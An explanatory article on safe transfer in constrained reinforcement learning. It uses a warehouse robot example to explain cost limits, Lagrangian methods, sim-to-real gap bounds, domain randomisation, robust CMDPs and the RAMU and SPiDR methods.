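# Safe transfer in reinforcement learning: keeping an agent within safety limits from training to deployment

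## The problem: an agent trained in one place and used in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward, which is higher for better results. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent towards actions that bring more reward. The agent makes mistakes as it learns, and these matter far more near people than in a board game.

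*Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Knight and Achiam, 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to move boxes around a warehouse without hitting shelves or people. If the robot began learning on the warehouse floor, it would have to cause collisions to learn to avoid them. It would also learn slowly, since simulated experience is often orders of magnitude faster and cheaper to collect. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) gives these as the two main reasons engineers rarely train high-stakes systems where they will use them. The robot therefore learns first in a training environment, such as a simulator or a laboratory, where errors do no harm, and then moves to the deployment environment, here the real warehouse. Safe transfer is the problem of keeping the robot within a safety limit there,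 from its first day and for as long as it keeps learning.

### Reward, cost and the limit

The robot carries a policy from the simulator to the warehouse. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for every box it delivers. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed tracking safety with a separate number, the cost, which counts unsafe events. The designer then sets a cost limit, the most cost a policy may incur on average. They argued against deducting from the reward for every accident instead, because a designer cannot check before training which deduction will produce the desired level of safety. If the deduction is too small, the agent will be unsafe,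 and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also conjectured that a cost would carry over between tasks better than a reward, because "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot's task.

The standard model of this arrangement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states of the environment, the actions open to the agent, the dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next), a reward function, a cost function, a cost limit d and a distribution of starting states. The goal is to find the policy π that solves

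maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, when the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A policy satisfies the constraint when J_C(π) is at or below d. Because J_C is an average, a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in some runs.

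Costs often occur some time after the action that caused them. For example, a robot that takes a corner too fast may hit a shelf a moment later. Many algorithms therefore train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward from a given state and action, and a cost critic that does the same for future cost. The policy then learns from these estimates without waiting for the outcome.

### The Lagrangian method

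Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number and have no place for a limit. The Lagrangian method gets round this by folding the limit into the objective. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the result as

maximise over π, minimise over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is an adjustable weight on cost. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes the expression arbitrarily low. If a policy stays within the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals J(π). The best policy under this expression is therefore the best one that stays within the limit.

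In practice an algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ by the rule

new λ = max(0, old λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

where η is a small step size. Let the cost count each touch of a shelf and each approach within half a metre of a person, and let the limit be 2 such events per episode, an episode being one round of work from start to finish. Driving fast, the robot delivers 10 boxes with 5 unsafe events. Driving carefully, it delivers 8 boxes with 2. (Discounting is left out.) At λ = 0.5, fast driving scores 10 − 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 8.5 and careful driving scores 8, so training pushes the policy towards speed. The robot now exceeds the limit by 3. With η = 0.1 the multiplier rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. Fast driving then scores only 7.6, careful driving still scores 8, and training pushes the other way. If the robot later became so careful that it caused 1 event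 per episode, the next update would lower λ to 0.7 and give it some room for speed again.

By the same arithmetic, if λ had started at zero, it would have needed three updates (0.3, 0.6, 0.9) before careful driving became the better choice, and the robot would have run a batch of episodes at more than twice the permitted cost before each one. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that this overshoot, and the oscillation that often follows it, come from the update rule, which responds only to accumulated violations. They added one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to rising cost, and both damped the oscillation.

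The remedy does not work everywhere. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compared the plain rule with the extended one on eight simulated tasks and found that neither was consistently better. On one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the plain rule finished training at an average cost of about 9 and the extended rule at about 27. The best value of the multiplier λ also varied greatly with the task, so a value that suits the simulator may well be wrong for the warehouse.

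### What can differ in deployment

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent meets in training and in deployment. Two surveys, *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), sort these differences by the part of the decision process they affect: what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, how the environment changes in response, and what reward follows. For safety, the list should also include differences in the kinds of obstacle and in the cost limit.

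Differences in dynamics are the most studied case. A real box may be heavier than the simulated one, or the floor more slippery, so a robot that allows only the braking distance it needed in simulation may hit a shelf. Zubia and colleagues varied a simulated robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values, which gave 64 versions of the same world.

Observations can differ between training and deployment even when the physics stays the same. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) models the two separately, with one function for how the state evolves and another for how sensors turn the state into readings. Dust on a camera lens changes only the readings, but it can still change the agent's actions because the policy chooses them from those readings alone.

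The agent may meet new kinds of obstacles in deployment. An agent that has only steered around stationary shelves has had no reason to learn to predict where a moving person will be in two seconds. Knight and Achiam studied this case by replacing walls with simulated people while keeping the reward the same.

The reward can change for two unrelated reasons. The robot may get a new job in the warehouse, such as taking boxes to a different bay. Or the job may be the same, but the simulated reward represents it poorly because the designer left something out.

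The cost limit can change too. A policy trained to cause at most 5 unsafe events may fail a limit of 2, but it will satisfy a looser limit, other things being equal. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) observed that most methods fix one limit during training and produce policies that are hard to use under another. An engineer can allow for this by training to a stricter limit than the warehouse requires, though the agent will then usually deliver fewer boxes.

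A safety guarantee covers only the differences between training and deployment that its proof allows. Tangri and Calliess let the dynamics and starting states differ between simulator and warehouse, but assume the same reward and cost functions in both. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) allows an entirely new reward, but requires the safety-relevant dynamics to stay the same. Neither result would cover an agent given a new job in a warehouse whose floor is more slippery than the simulator's.

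### Three demands

"The robot should be safe in deployment" can mean at least three things. Here, π₀ is the policy the robot brings from the simulator, and π₁, π₂, …, π_K are the policies it then learns in the warehouse.

- **Safety at first contact:** J_C(π₀) ≤ d, with cost measured in the warehouse. The robot must meet the limit before it has learned anything there.
- **Safety throughout learning:** J_C(π_k) ≤ d for every k from 0 to K. No update may produce a policy that breaks the limit, even for a short time.
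- **Safety at the end:** J_C(π_K) ≤ d. Only the finished policy has to comply.

Safety throughout learning includes safety at first contact and safety at the end of training, but a robot can be safe at both points and dangerous in between. The CMDP objective covers only the final policy, and theoretical results on the Lagrangian method mostly concern the policy that training eventually settles on. That is enough in a simulator but not in the warehouse, where every intermediate policy controls a real robot. Safety at first contact long received little attention. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) noted that work on transfer typically tried to reduce the data needed in a new environment and overlooked the danger of running a policy there before any adaptation. Nine years later, Tangri and Calliess required safety throughout learning in a probabilistic form: the chance that even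 one deployed policy breaks the limit had to stay below a small fixed number, however many updates followed.

If the robot stops learning when it leaves the simulator, π₀ is also its last policy, and the three demands coincide as long as the warehouse does not change.

### Measuring a transfer

Researchers compare methods by plotting average cost against experience in the deployment environment, usually next to the curve for an agent trained there from scratch. The invented figures below give the average number of unsafe events per episode, with the limit again at 2.

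| Episodes in the warehouse | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 | 501–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from scratch | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained in simulation first | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both robots exceed the safety limit at first but end within it, so they would look equally safe in a test of the finished policies. The robot from the simulator meets the limit in episodes 101 to 200, then exceeds it again in episodes 201 to 300.

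Yang and colleagues define the *safety jump-start* as how much closer to the limit the transferred agent is than an untrained agent in the first episodes, which here is 12 − 4 = 8 events per episode. If the transferred agent began at 1, below the limit of 2, they would count only the distance from 12 to 2, because they treat any cost below the limit as equal to the limit. Zubia and colleagues use a relative change and reverse the sign, so that lower is better, which gives (4 − 12) / 12, or about −67%. They describe −100% as a fully safe transfer, but their formula also treats costs below the limit as equal to it, so the best possible score in this example is (2 − 12) / 12, or about −83%. Scores approach −100% only when the untrained agent's cost is many times the limit.

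*Time to safety* is the amount of experience an agent needs before it meets the limit and keeps to it. Zubia and colleagues' definition excludes temporary success. The robot from the simulator met the limit temporarily after 100 episodes but kept to it only from episode 300, so its time to safety is 300 episodes. The robot that learned from scratch needed 400. Papers usually report the difference, which is 100 episodes here.

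*Cumulative cost in deployment* counts every unsafe event. The total is 3,300 for the robot that learned from scratch and 1,300 for the other. Ray and colleagues recommend a related measure, the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total experience. Stooke and colleagues count only the excess over the limit. If we treat each block of a hundred episodes as one round of learning, their measure is 22 for the first robot and 3 for the second. The ratio between the robots is much larger than it is for the totals because this measure excludes the cost that the limit permits.

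All these figures exclude what happened in the training environment, which is reasonable for a simulator but less so for a laboratory with people in it. A robot that never moves would score perfectly on all of them, so papers also report the reward curve, with a *return jump-start* and a *time to optimum* defined in the same way.

### Four views on what to do

Researchers disagree about how much of the work of keeping the robot safe should happen before deployment. Some want to do all of it beforehand, by training the policy in so many varied or pessimistic simulations that it can run in the warehouse without further training, which is known as zero-shot transfer. Others expect any such policy to meet conditions in the warehouse that its training didn't cover, so they would fine-tune it there, continuing its training on warehouse data under the same cost limit. Yang and colleagues, and later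 Zubia and colleagues, also deploy a guide, a separate policy trained only to behave safely, and use it to protect and teach the policy that is learning the job. Tangri and Calliess keep a baseline policy, one already accepted as safe, in control of the robot and replace it with a new policy only after a statistical test on the baseline's data.

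## Why meeting the limit in training does not ensure it in deployment

The same policy can meet the cost limit in the simulator and exceed it in the warehouse. If the two differ only in their starting states and dynamics, there is an upper bound on the difference between the policy's costs in each. Tangri and Calliess use a version of this bound from a family of results known as the simulation lemma.

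### How far cost can rise

Let J̃_C(π) be the expected cost of policy π in the simulator and J_C(π) its expected cost in the warehouse. The cost of a single step is at most c_max, so the robot's future cost from any situation is at most c_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = c_max/(1−γ). It reaches this bound only if every step from then on has the maximum cost.

The bound uses total variation distance to measure how much the environments differ. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. ε₀ is the distance between the simulator's and the warehouse's distributions over starting states. ε_T is the distance between their distributions over the next state, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in the simulator.

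Now imagine a run that follows the simulator's dynamics for the first t steps and the warehouse's from then on. With t = 0 the robot is subject to real dynamics throughout, and as t grows the run turns into a pure simulator run. Raising t by one changes a single transition. This can alter the expected cost only by sending the robot to a different next state, so the effect is at most the total variation distance at that step times c_max/(1−γ), discounted by γ^(t+1). Adding up the effects for all t gives a factor of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). A difference in starting states happens only once and adds at most ε₀ × c_max/(1−γ). Together:

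J_C(π) ≤ J̃_C(π) + c_max/(1−γ) × (ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1−γ))

Suppose an unsafe step costs 1, γ is 0.99, and the robot starts from the same places in both environments. Its cost in the simulator is 5 and the limit is 10. If the dynamics error ε_T is 0.001, the gap can be as large as 100 × 99 × 0.001 = 9.9, so the cost in the warehouse can reach 14.9. If ε_T is 0.0005, the gap is at most 4.95 and the warehouse cost is at most 9.95, just within the limit. To be certain of meeting the limit when ε_T is 0.001, the engineer would have to train the robot to a simulator cost of 0.1 or less.

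Such small errors matter because the robot can depart from the simulation at many steps, and each departure can affect everything after it. At γ = 0.99, all the steps of a run together count as much as about 100 undiscounted ones, so there are roughly 100 chances of an error, each of which can change the total cost by up to 100 units. At γ = 0.995, both figures double and the same dynamics error allows a gap of 39.8. By contrast, a difference of 0.001 in the starting states adds at most 0.1 at γ = 0.99.

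Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, constructed a worst case with only two states. Put in terms of cost, the simulated robot stays in a safe state forever. In the real environment, it has a 0.001 chance at each step of falling into a trap that it never leaves and where every step costs 1. The expected cost is 0 in the simulator and about 9.0 in reality. The standard bound gives 9.9 because it counts a new error at every step, although a robot already in the trap cannot fall in again. Lobel and Parr proved that if the dynamics error is at most ε in every state, the largest possible gap is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε)) for c_max = 1 and identical starting states.

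| Dynamics error per step | Largest gap, standard bound | Largest gap, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.0005 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |

The standard bound in the last row is almost useless, since no policy's cost can exceed 100 anyway. The tighter figures require the error to be small in every state. Tangri and Calliess's ε_T is an average, so it can be small even if one state has a large error. For example, a simulator might miss a 10% chance of falling into the trap on the first step and be perfect afterwards. The first step carries 1% of the discounted weight, so ε_T is again 0.001, but the gap is 0.99 × 0.1 × 100, the full 9.9.

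These figures are worst-case bounds, not forecasts. The bound assumes that every departure from the simulation turns a harmless future into the most costly one, but most departures leave the robot only slightly to one side of its simulated position. The real cost can also be lower than the simulated cost. For example, a simulator whose floor is more slippery than the real one will usually overstate the cost of driving fast. Tangri and Calliess point out that the gap reduces the safety margin only when the simulator underestimates the cost.

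Total variation distance can also exaggerate small errors when a machine moves through continuous space. If the simulator places the robot at exactly 1.00 metres and it actually stops at exactly 1.01, the two distributions have no outcome in common and the distance is 1, the maximum. In such cases, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the states are and would be one centimetre here. Using it requires the extra assumption that future cost does not jump when the state changes slightly, which is doubtful for a robot passing a centimetre from a shelf.

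Calculating any of these distances requires knowing the real dynamics, which the simulator was meant to replace. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining how a small error can violate the limit than for certifying a particular robot.

### Why an optimised policy is exposed

The robot in the example had a cost of 5 against a limit of 10, but training would not normally leave so much room. Where speed earns reward and also causes accidents, the best policy under the constraint has a cost equal to the limit. Training moves towards that policy because the Lagrange multiplier falls whenever cost is below the limit. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on two simulated tasks the cost of training episodes moved closer to the limit as learning went on, even though the paper's method deliberately leans towards overestimating cost.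 If the simulator underestimates cost by any amount, a policy with a cost of 10 in the simulator will exceed a limit of 10 in the warehouse.

Optimisation also makes the simulator's results more likely to be too optimistic. A training algorithm compares many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well in the simulator, including some that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them. For example, if the simulator does not register contact when the robot brushes a certain shelf, the algorithm may settle on a route that brushes it. Dann and colleagues observe that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

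In one example, an agent has to cross a plane divided by a wall. The wall has one narrow gap, and a strong wind in and before the gap pushes the agent downwards. The simulator was first trained on data from an agent moving at random, which did not cover the gap properly, so it got the wind wrong there. Any policy that solves the task has to go through the gap, where the simulator is wrong, even though tests at random points would have shown it to be accurate almost everywhere.

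One remedy is to use a second agent to find where the simulator's predictions are worst, and to collect more data there. On a pendulum task, this raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076, but lowered the error in regions where the dynamics change sharply from 0.178 to 0.081. In another experiment, on four control tasks, policies trained only in the resulting simulators earned close to the best possible reward in the original environments, while policies trained in conventionally learned simulators failed on three of the four. The original environments were also simulated, and the experiment measured reward without a cost limit. It shows that policies can come to rely on a simulator's errors during training, but not how often those errors make a policy unsafe.

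The ε_T in the bound is an average over the situations a particular policy visits, so it depends on the policy as well as the simulator. A cautious policy that keeps to the wide aisles may have a tiny ε_T, while the policy that replaces it after another week of training may have a large one in the same simulator. It would therefore not be safe to measure the gap once and reuse the figure for a new policy.

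### Cost critics that err on the low side

Random errors in a cost critic's estimates can also make cost look too low, regardless of the warehouse. Suppose two actions both have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average, but an algorithm that reduces cost picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 4 in three cases out of four and 6 in the fourth, so it averages 4.5, although the action's true cost is still 5. The critic then uses such estimates as training targets for earlier situations, so the error spreads to them and can accumulate.

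In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested whether critics underestimate cost in practice by comparing their estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested the extended Lagrangian rule of Stooke and colleagues and Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that restricts how far each update may move the policy. With both methods, the critics consistently underestimated cost by a significant margin in the environments tested. This is most harmful for actions that bring high reward at an unacceptable cost, because they then look acceptable and the agent chooses them more often.

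Wu and colleagues found the same bias in a Lagrangian method that learns from stored experience, much of it collected under earlier policies. They also explain why an error in estimating cost does more damage than an equal error in estimating reward. To improve its reward, the agent only has to rank its actions correctly, which it can do even if every estimate is 20% too low. But the method has to compare the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 and the true cost is 10.2 but the estimate is 9.9, the Lagrange multiplier falls when it should rise.

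Engineers can easily check for critic bias in the simulator by running the finished policy for many episodes and counting the unsafe events. The count does not depend on the critic, so if they do this check, critic bias alone should not lead them to release a policy that is unsafe in simulation. The bias is harder to deal with if the robot keeps learning in the warehouse, because unsafe events there have to happen before anyone can count them.

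### Averaging over many simulators

Domain randomisation trains the agent in many simulators, which differ in quantities such as friction and mass, because any one simulator can be wrong. In its usual form, it requires the average cost across all the simulators to stay within the limit.

The policy's expected cost can vary widely between simulators even when the average meets the limit. Suppose half the simulators have a dry floor, where the expected cost is 2, and half have a wet floor, where it is 18. The average is 10, so the policy meets a limit of 10. But the real warehouse has only one floor, and if it is wet, the robot's expected cost will exceed the limit by 8. The average matches the expected cost in deployment only if the real warehouse is, in effect, a random draw from the engineer's collection of simulators.

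The second weakness remains even if every simulator is nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the agent makes only one choice that matters, between a bold action and a cautious one. It then moves either to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, or to a state that brings neither. In all the simulators, the bold action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 and the cautious action with probability 0.50. In reality the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. The error here is 0.01, but the example works for any small error. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, reaching the costly state brings a total discounted reward of 99 and a total discounted cost of 99. The cost limit is 50.49.

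The bold action has a cost of 99 × 0.51 = 50.49 in every simulator, which is exactly the limit, and it earns more than the cautious action, so training selects it. In reality its cost is 51.48, whereas the cautious action would have met the limit with a cost of 50.49. Reweighting the simulators does not help, because they all underestimate the bold action's cost. The excess of 0.99 is small and equals the maximum that Tangri and Calliess's formula allows for this policy, but it violates the limit because the policy had no margin in training.

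As and colleagues also tested domain randomisation on two physical machines, a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1 four-legged robot. They trained each policy only in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. The policies for both machines met the limit in simulation but clearly broke it on the hardware. These few trials show that the problem occurs outside constructed examples, though not how common it is. As and colleagues respond by adding a penalty, derived from their own Wasserstein version of the bound, to the simulated cost.

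### When safety carries over exactly

Yang and colleagues proved that any policy that is safe in the training environment is also safe in deployment if three assumptions hold. The robot must have the same actions in both environments, the limit in deployment must be no stricter than the limit in training, and a mapping, written Ξ, must turn each deployment state into a training state without losing information that affects cost.

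The mapping works by leaving out detail. A state in the warehouse might include the robot's position, the positions of the shelves, and the bay to which the current box should go. The training state might contain only the first two. Write Q^c_π(s, a) for the expected future cost of taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. The third assumption is then

if Ξ(s) = Ξ(s′), then Q^c_π(s, a) = Q^c_π(s′, a) for every action a and every policy π

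Two warehouse states may share a training state only if the same action leads to the same expected future cost from both. The proof again uses a run that starts in one environment and switches to the other, but this time the expected cost is the same whenever the switch happens. A policy's cost in training therefore equals its cost in deployment. Since the deployment limit is at least as high as the training limit, a policy that meets the training limit also meets the deployment limit.

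For the warehouse robot, the first two assumptions are easy to check. The simulated and real robots take the same steering and speed commands, and the engineer knows both limits. If a worn motor makes the real robot respond more slowly, the same commands have different consequences, and the third assumption has to cover this difference.

Read literally, that assumption fails even in the simple case of the missing bay, because it covers every policy. A policy that drives fast towards bay A and slowly towards bay B has different future costs in two states that differ only in the destination. But the proof uses the assumption only for policies transferred from training, which cannot treat the bays differently because they have never received the destination. Under this weaker reading, a new destination or box colour is harmless. The gap bound is stricter, because total variation distance would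 count a change in box colour as a simulator error even though it has no effect on cost.

Heavier boxes, however, break the assumption, because the same command in the same position now carries a higher risk of hitting a shelf. People walking through the aisles break it too. A mapping that leaves them out treats an empty aisle and an occupied one as the same state, although driving ahead has very different consequences in each.

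A deeper problem is that Yang and colleagues construct the training environment from the deployment environment, by merging states and averaging the real transition probabilities and costs within each merged group. Engineers work in the opposite direction, writing a simulator from estimates of mass and friction before anyone has measured the real values. Even if the simulator omits only irrelevant detail, its value for friction can be wrong. The theorem shows that a simplified training environment can still be safe, but it does not cover errors in those estimates.

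The theorem also covers only policies that could have run in training. The transferred policy is safe on its first day because it ignores the destination, but this also means it cannot deliver a box to the right bay. The robot needs a policy that takes the destination into account, and the theorem does not cover such a policy. Yang and colleagues therefore use the transferred policy only as a guide.

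## The case for preparing in training and then deploying without further learning

If even one accident is unacceptable, the first policy the robot runs in the warehouse must already be safe, so it has to be trained somewhere else, even if engineers plan to fine-tune it later. Supporters of zero-shot transfer conclude that engineers should do all the training in simulation, where experience is plentiful. On a single graphics card, As and colleagues ran 200 million simulated steps in under an hour. A real robot making ten decisions a second would have to run non-stop for about 230 days to collect as many.

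An update in the warehouse can undo a safe habit that the robot learned in simulation, and it produces a new policy that nobody has checked against the safety limits. Freezing the policy avoids both problems because the robot keeps running the policy that the engineers tested.

All this depends on preparing the robot for a warehouse whose exact friction, weights and delays the engineer doesn't know.

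### Training across many simulators

The usual method is domain randomisation, in which the engineer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity and draws the training simulators' settings from those ranges. The hope is that the real world falls somewhere inside the range of training environments (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026). *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that use software tools, replacing sensor noise with noisy text and physical clutter with irrelevant tools.

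Training on a wider range of conditions than deployment requires helps policies transfer. According to *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), policies for the Go1 robot transferred very well after training at up to three times the forward speed required in the real test. Policies that never trained above the test speed were less robust on the real robot.

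But training on a wider range of conditions helps only if the engineer varies the right ones. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a race car with its throttle setting drawn from between 0.4 and 0.6, then widened the range in stages to between 0.1 and 0.9. The policies still broke the cost limit in a test environment with more realistic physics, because varying the throttle could not make up for the tyre forces that the training simulator left out.

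### Optimising against the worst case

Domain randomisation also lets a low cost on dry floors make up for a high cost on wet ones. A robust CMDP does not allow this. The engineer specifies a set P of possible dynamics, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that solves

maximise (lowest J_p(π) for any p in P) subject to (highest J_C,p(π) for any p in P) ≤ d

where J_p and J_C,p are the expected reward and cost under dynamics p. If the real dynamics belong to P, any policy that meets the constraint is safe in the warehouse.

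Two 2020 papers, *Robust Constrained-MDPs* and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, were among the first to bring this idea to deep reinforcement learning. To keep the worst case computable, researchers often assume that the set is rectangular, meaning that the dynamics at each state and action can vary independently of the rest. This can make the policy too cautious, because the set may include unrealistic cases, such as a floor that is slippery only where the robot brakes.

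Robust CMDPs are hard to solve because the dynamics that are worst for reward may not be the ones that are worst for cost. Suppose P contains a warehouse with a slippery floor and a warehouse with heavy boxes. A robot that drives fast delivers 10 boxes with 5 unsafe events on the slippery floor, and 7 boxes with 2 unsafe events when the boxes are heavy. The robust CMDP gives this policy a reward of 7 and a cost of 5, which come from different warehouses. In an ordinary CMDP, the Lagrangian method can subtract λ times the cost from the reward at each step and let a standard algorithm maximise the result. That doesn't work here because no single warehouse produces both the worst reward and the worst cost. Ganguly (2025) points out in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that, for the same reason, the standard method for unconstrained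 robust problems can't be applied to the combined score either.

Improving the policy in small steps can also fail. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two possible dynamics. At one policy, any small change that improves the objective under the first dynamics worsens the constraint under the second by the same amount. The two effects cancel and training stops, although a very different policy would score better. The paper proposed working on only the objective or the constraint at any one time, whichever exceeds its threshold by more, but its proof that this finds a near-optimal policy is wrong, according to an erratum.

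*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error matters. In its example, which has a single cost to minimise and two possible dynamics, training can get stuck at a worst-case cost of 0.505 although another policy achieves 0.1. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal policy for robust CMDPs is NP-hard even when the set of dynamics is rectangular, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Even deciding whether any policy can meet several limits at once is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest problems, and a particular warehouse may be much easier. Efficient methods exist when the set is rectangular and there is only one cost to minimise, because the difficulty comes from pursuing several goals at once.

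Some methods avoid the conflict by changing the procedure. *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) takes the worst case of reward and cost combined, so that both come from the same dynamics. However, the cost may be higher under other dynamics, so the policy may break the limit there. Ganguly's method instead reduces the worst-case cost while the policy breaks the limit, and raises the worst-case reward once it complies.

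### RAMU: giving more weight to bad outcomes

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) presents RAMU, a method that needs only one training environment and does not search for the worst dynamics. For each movement the robot makes, the algorithm generates five altered versions, with each component of the movement up to 20% larger or smaller. It estimates the future cost of each version and takes a weighted average in which the worst counts most. In the main experiments, the weights are about 46%, 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%, from worst to best. If the estimates are 8, 6, 5, 4 and 2, the plain average is 5 and the weighted average is 6.3. The cost critic learns from the higher figure, so the policy behaves as if bad outcomes were more likely than they are. The reward critic gives the most weight to the lowest reward.

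They proved that this is equivalent to optimising against an adversary who can change the probabilities of the altered versions within certain bounds, and differently for reward and cost. The guarantee therefore covers only the kinds of alteration the engineer has included.

Queeney and Benosman trained policies on five simulated tasks with a limit of 100 unsafe steps in every 1,000, then tested them in environments with altered physics. The table gives cost and reward relative to ordinary constrained training in one environment.

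| Training method | Policies within the limit | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong quantity varied | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU with a plain average | 74% | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Domain randomisation, right quantity varied | 76% | 0.72 | 1.14 |
| RAMU | 80% | 0.51 | 1.08 |
| Adversary interferes with 5% of actions | 82% | 0.48 | 1.05 |

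Domain randomisation lost nearly all its benefit when the quantity the engineer varied in training was not the one that changed in the test. RAMU did well without information about what would change, but it still broke the safety limit in a fifth of the tests, which is a poor record if even one accident is intolerable.

### SPiDR: charging for uncertainty

As and colleagues keep domain randomisation but make the robot pay for entering situations in which the simulators may be wrong. Their method, SPiDR, starts from a version of the gap bound in the previous section:

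J_C(π) ≤ J̃_C(π) + γL/(1−γ) × W(π)

J̃_C(π) is now the average cost over all the simulators. W(π) is the average Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, over the states the policy visits in simulation. L is the most that expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 0.1 unsafe events per centimetre, and the simulators misplace the robot by 0.2 centimetres at every step. The gap between real and simulated cost is then at most 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.98, so the robot will stay within a limit of 10 if its average cost in simulation is at most 8.02.

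The engineer could train to a limit of 8.02, but the simulators' error varies by situation. It may be tiny when the robot crawls along a straight aisle and large when it brakes hard in a corner. SPiDR therefore adds a penalty to the cost of each step, in proportion to the error in that situation. In the example, a penalty of γL × 0.2 = 0.0198 per step adds up to the same 1.98 over a discounted run, but the robot can now reduce this total by avoiding situations where the error is large. As and colleagues use a larger penalty, based on the error of the worst simulator in each situation and multiplied by an additional factor of 1/(1−γ), which the bound does not require.

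Simulation alone is not enough to calculate this penalty, because both L and the error depend on the real warehouse. In place of the error, SPiDR uses how much the predictions of several simulators differ. Each simulator starts from the same state and action and predicts the next state. The algorithm then adds up the variances of the predictions over all the components of the state. If four simulators predict that the robot will stop after 100, 102, 104 and 106 centimetres, the variance is 5. If they predict 100, 100, 101 and 101, it is 0.25. SPiDR multiplies the variance by a penalty weight, written κ here because λ already stands for the Lagrange multiplier. With κ = 0.1, the first set of predictions adds 0.5 to the robot's cost and the second adds 0.025.

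The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw N simulators from the engineer's ranges and, for each of them, n more that only make predictions.
2. Run the policy in the N simulators. At each step, compute the variance v of the n predictions and record c + κv in place of the cost c.
3. Train the policy on these records with any CMDP algorithm, such as the Lagrangian method, under the original limit d.
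4. Deploy the finished policy without further learning.

Only the second step and the extra simulators it needs are new. The rest is ordinary domain randomisation.

### What the theorem guarantees

As and colleagues proved that if a policy's average cost in simulation, including the true penalty, is at most d, then its real cost is also at most d. This holds because the true penalty is at least as large as the gap between simulation and reality, so the penalised cost is at least as large as the real cost. The theorem assumes that future cost changes gradually with the state, that the simulators' error is finite, and that some policy can meet the limit with the penalty included.

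This theorem concerns the true penalty, but the algorithm uses disagreement. A second theorem connects them. With high probability, the largest error of any simulator in a given situation is at most

C₁v + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

where C₁ to C₄ grow at most logarithmically with n. The last two terms shrink as the engineer adds simulators, but the term with ε does not. Here ε limits how far the real dynamics may lie from the average of the simulators, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is infinite if something can happen in the warehouse that is impossible in every simulator. The theorem therefore requires the simulators to give every real outcome at least some chance.

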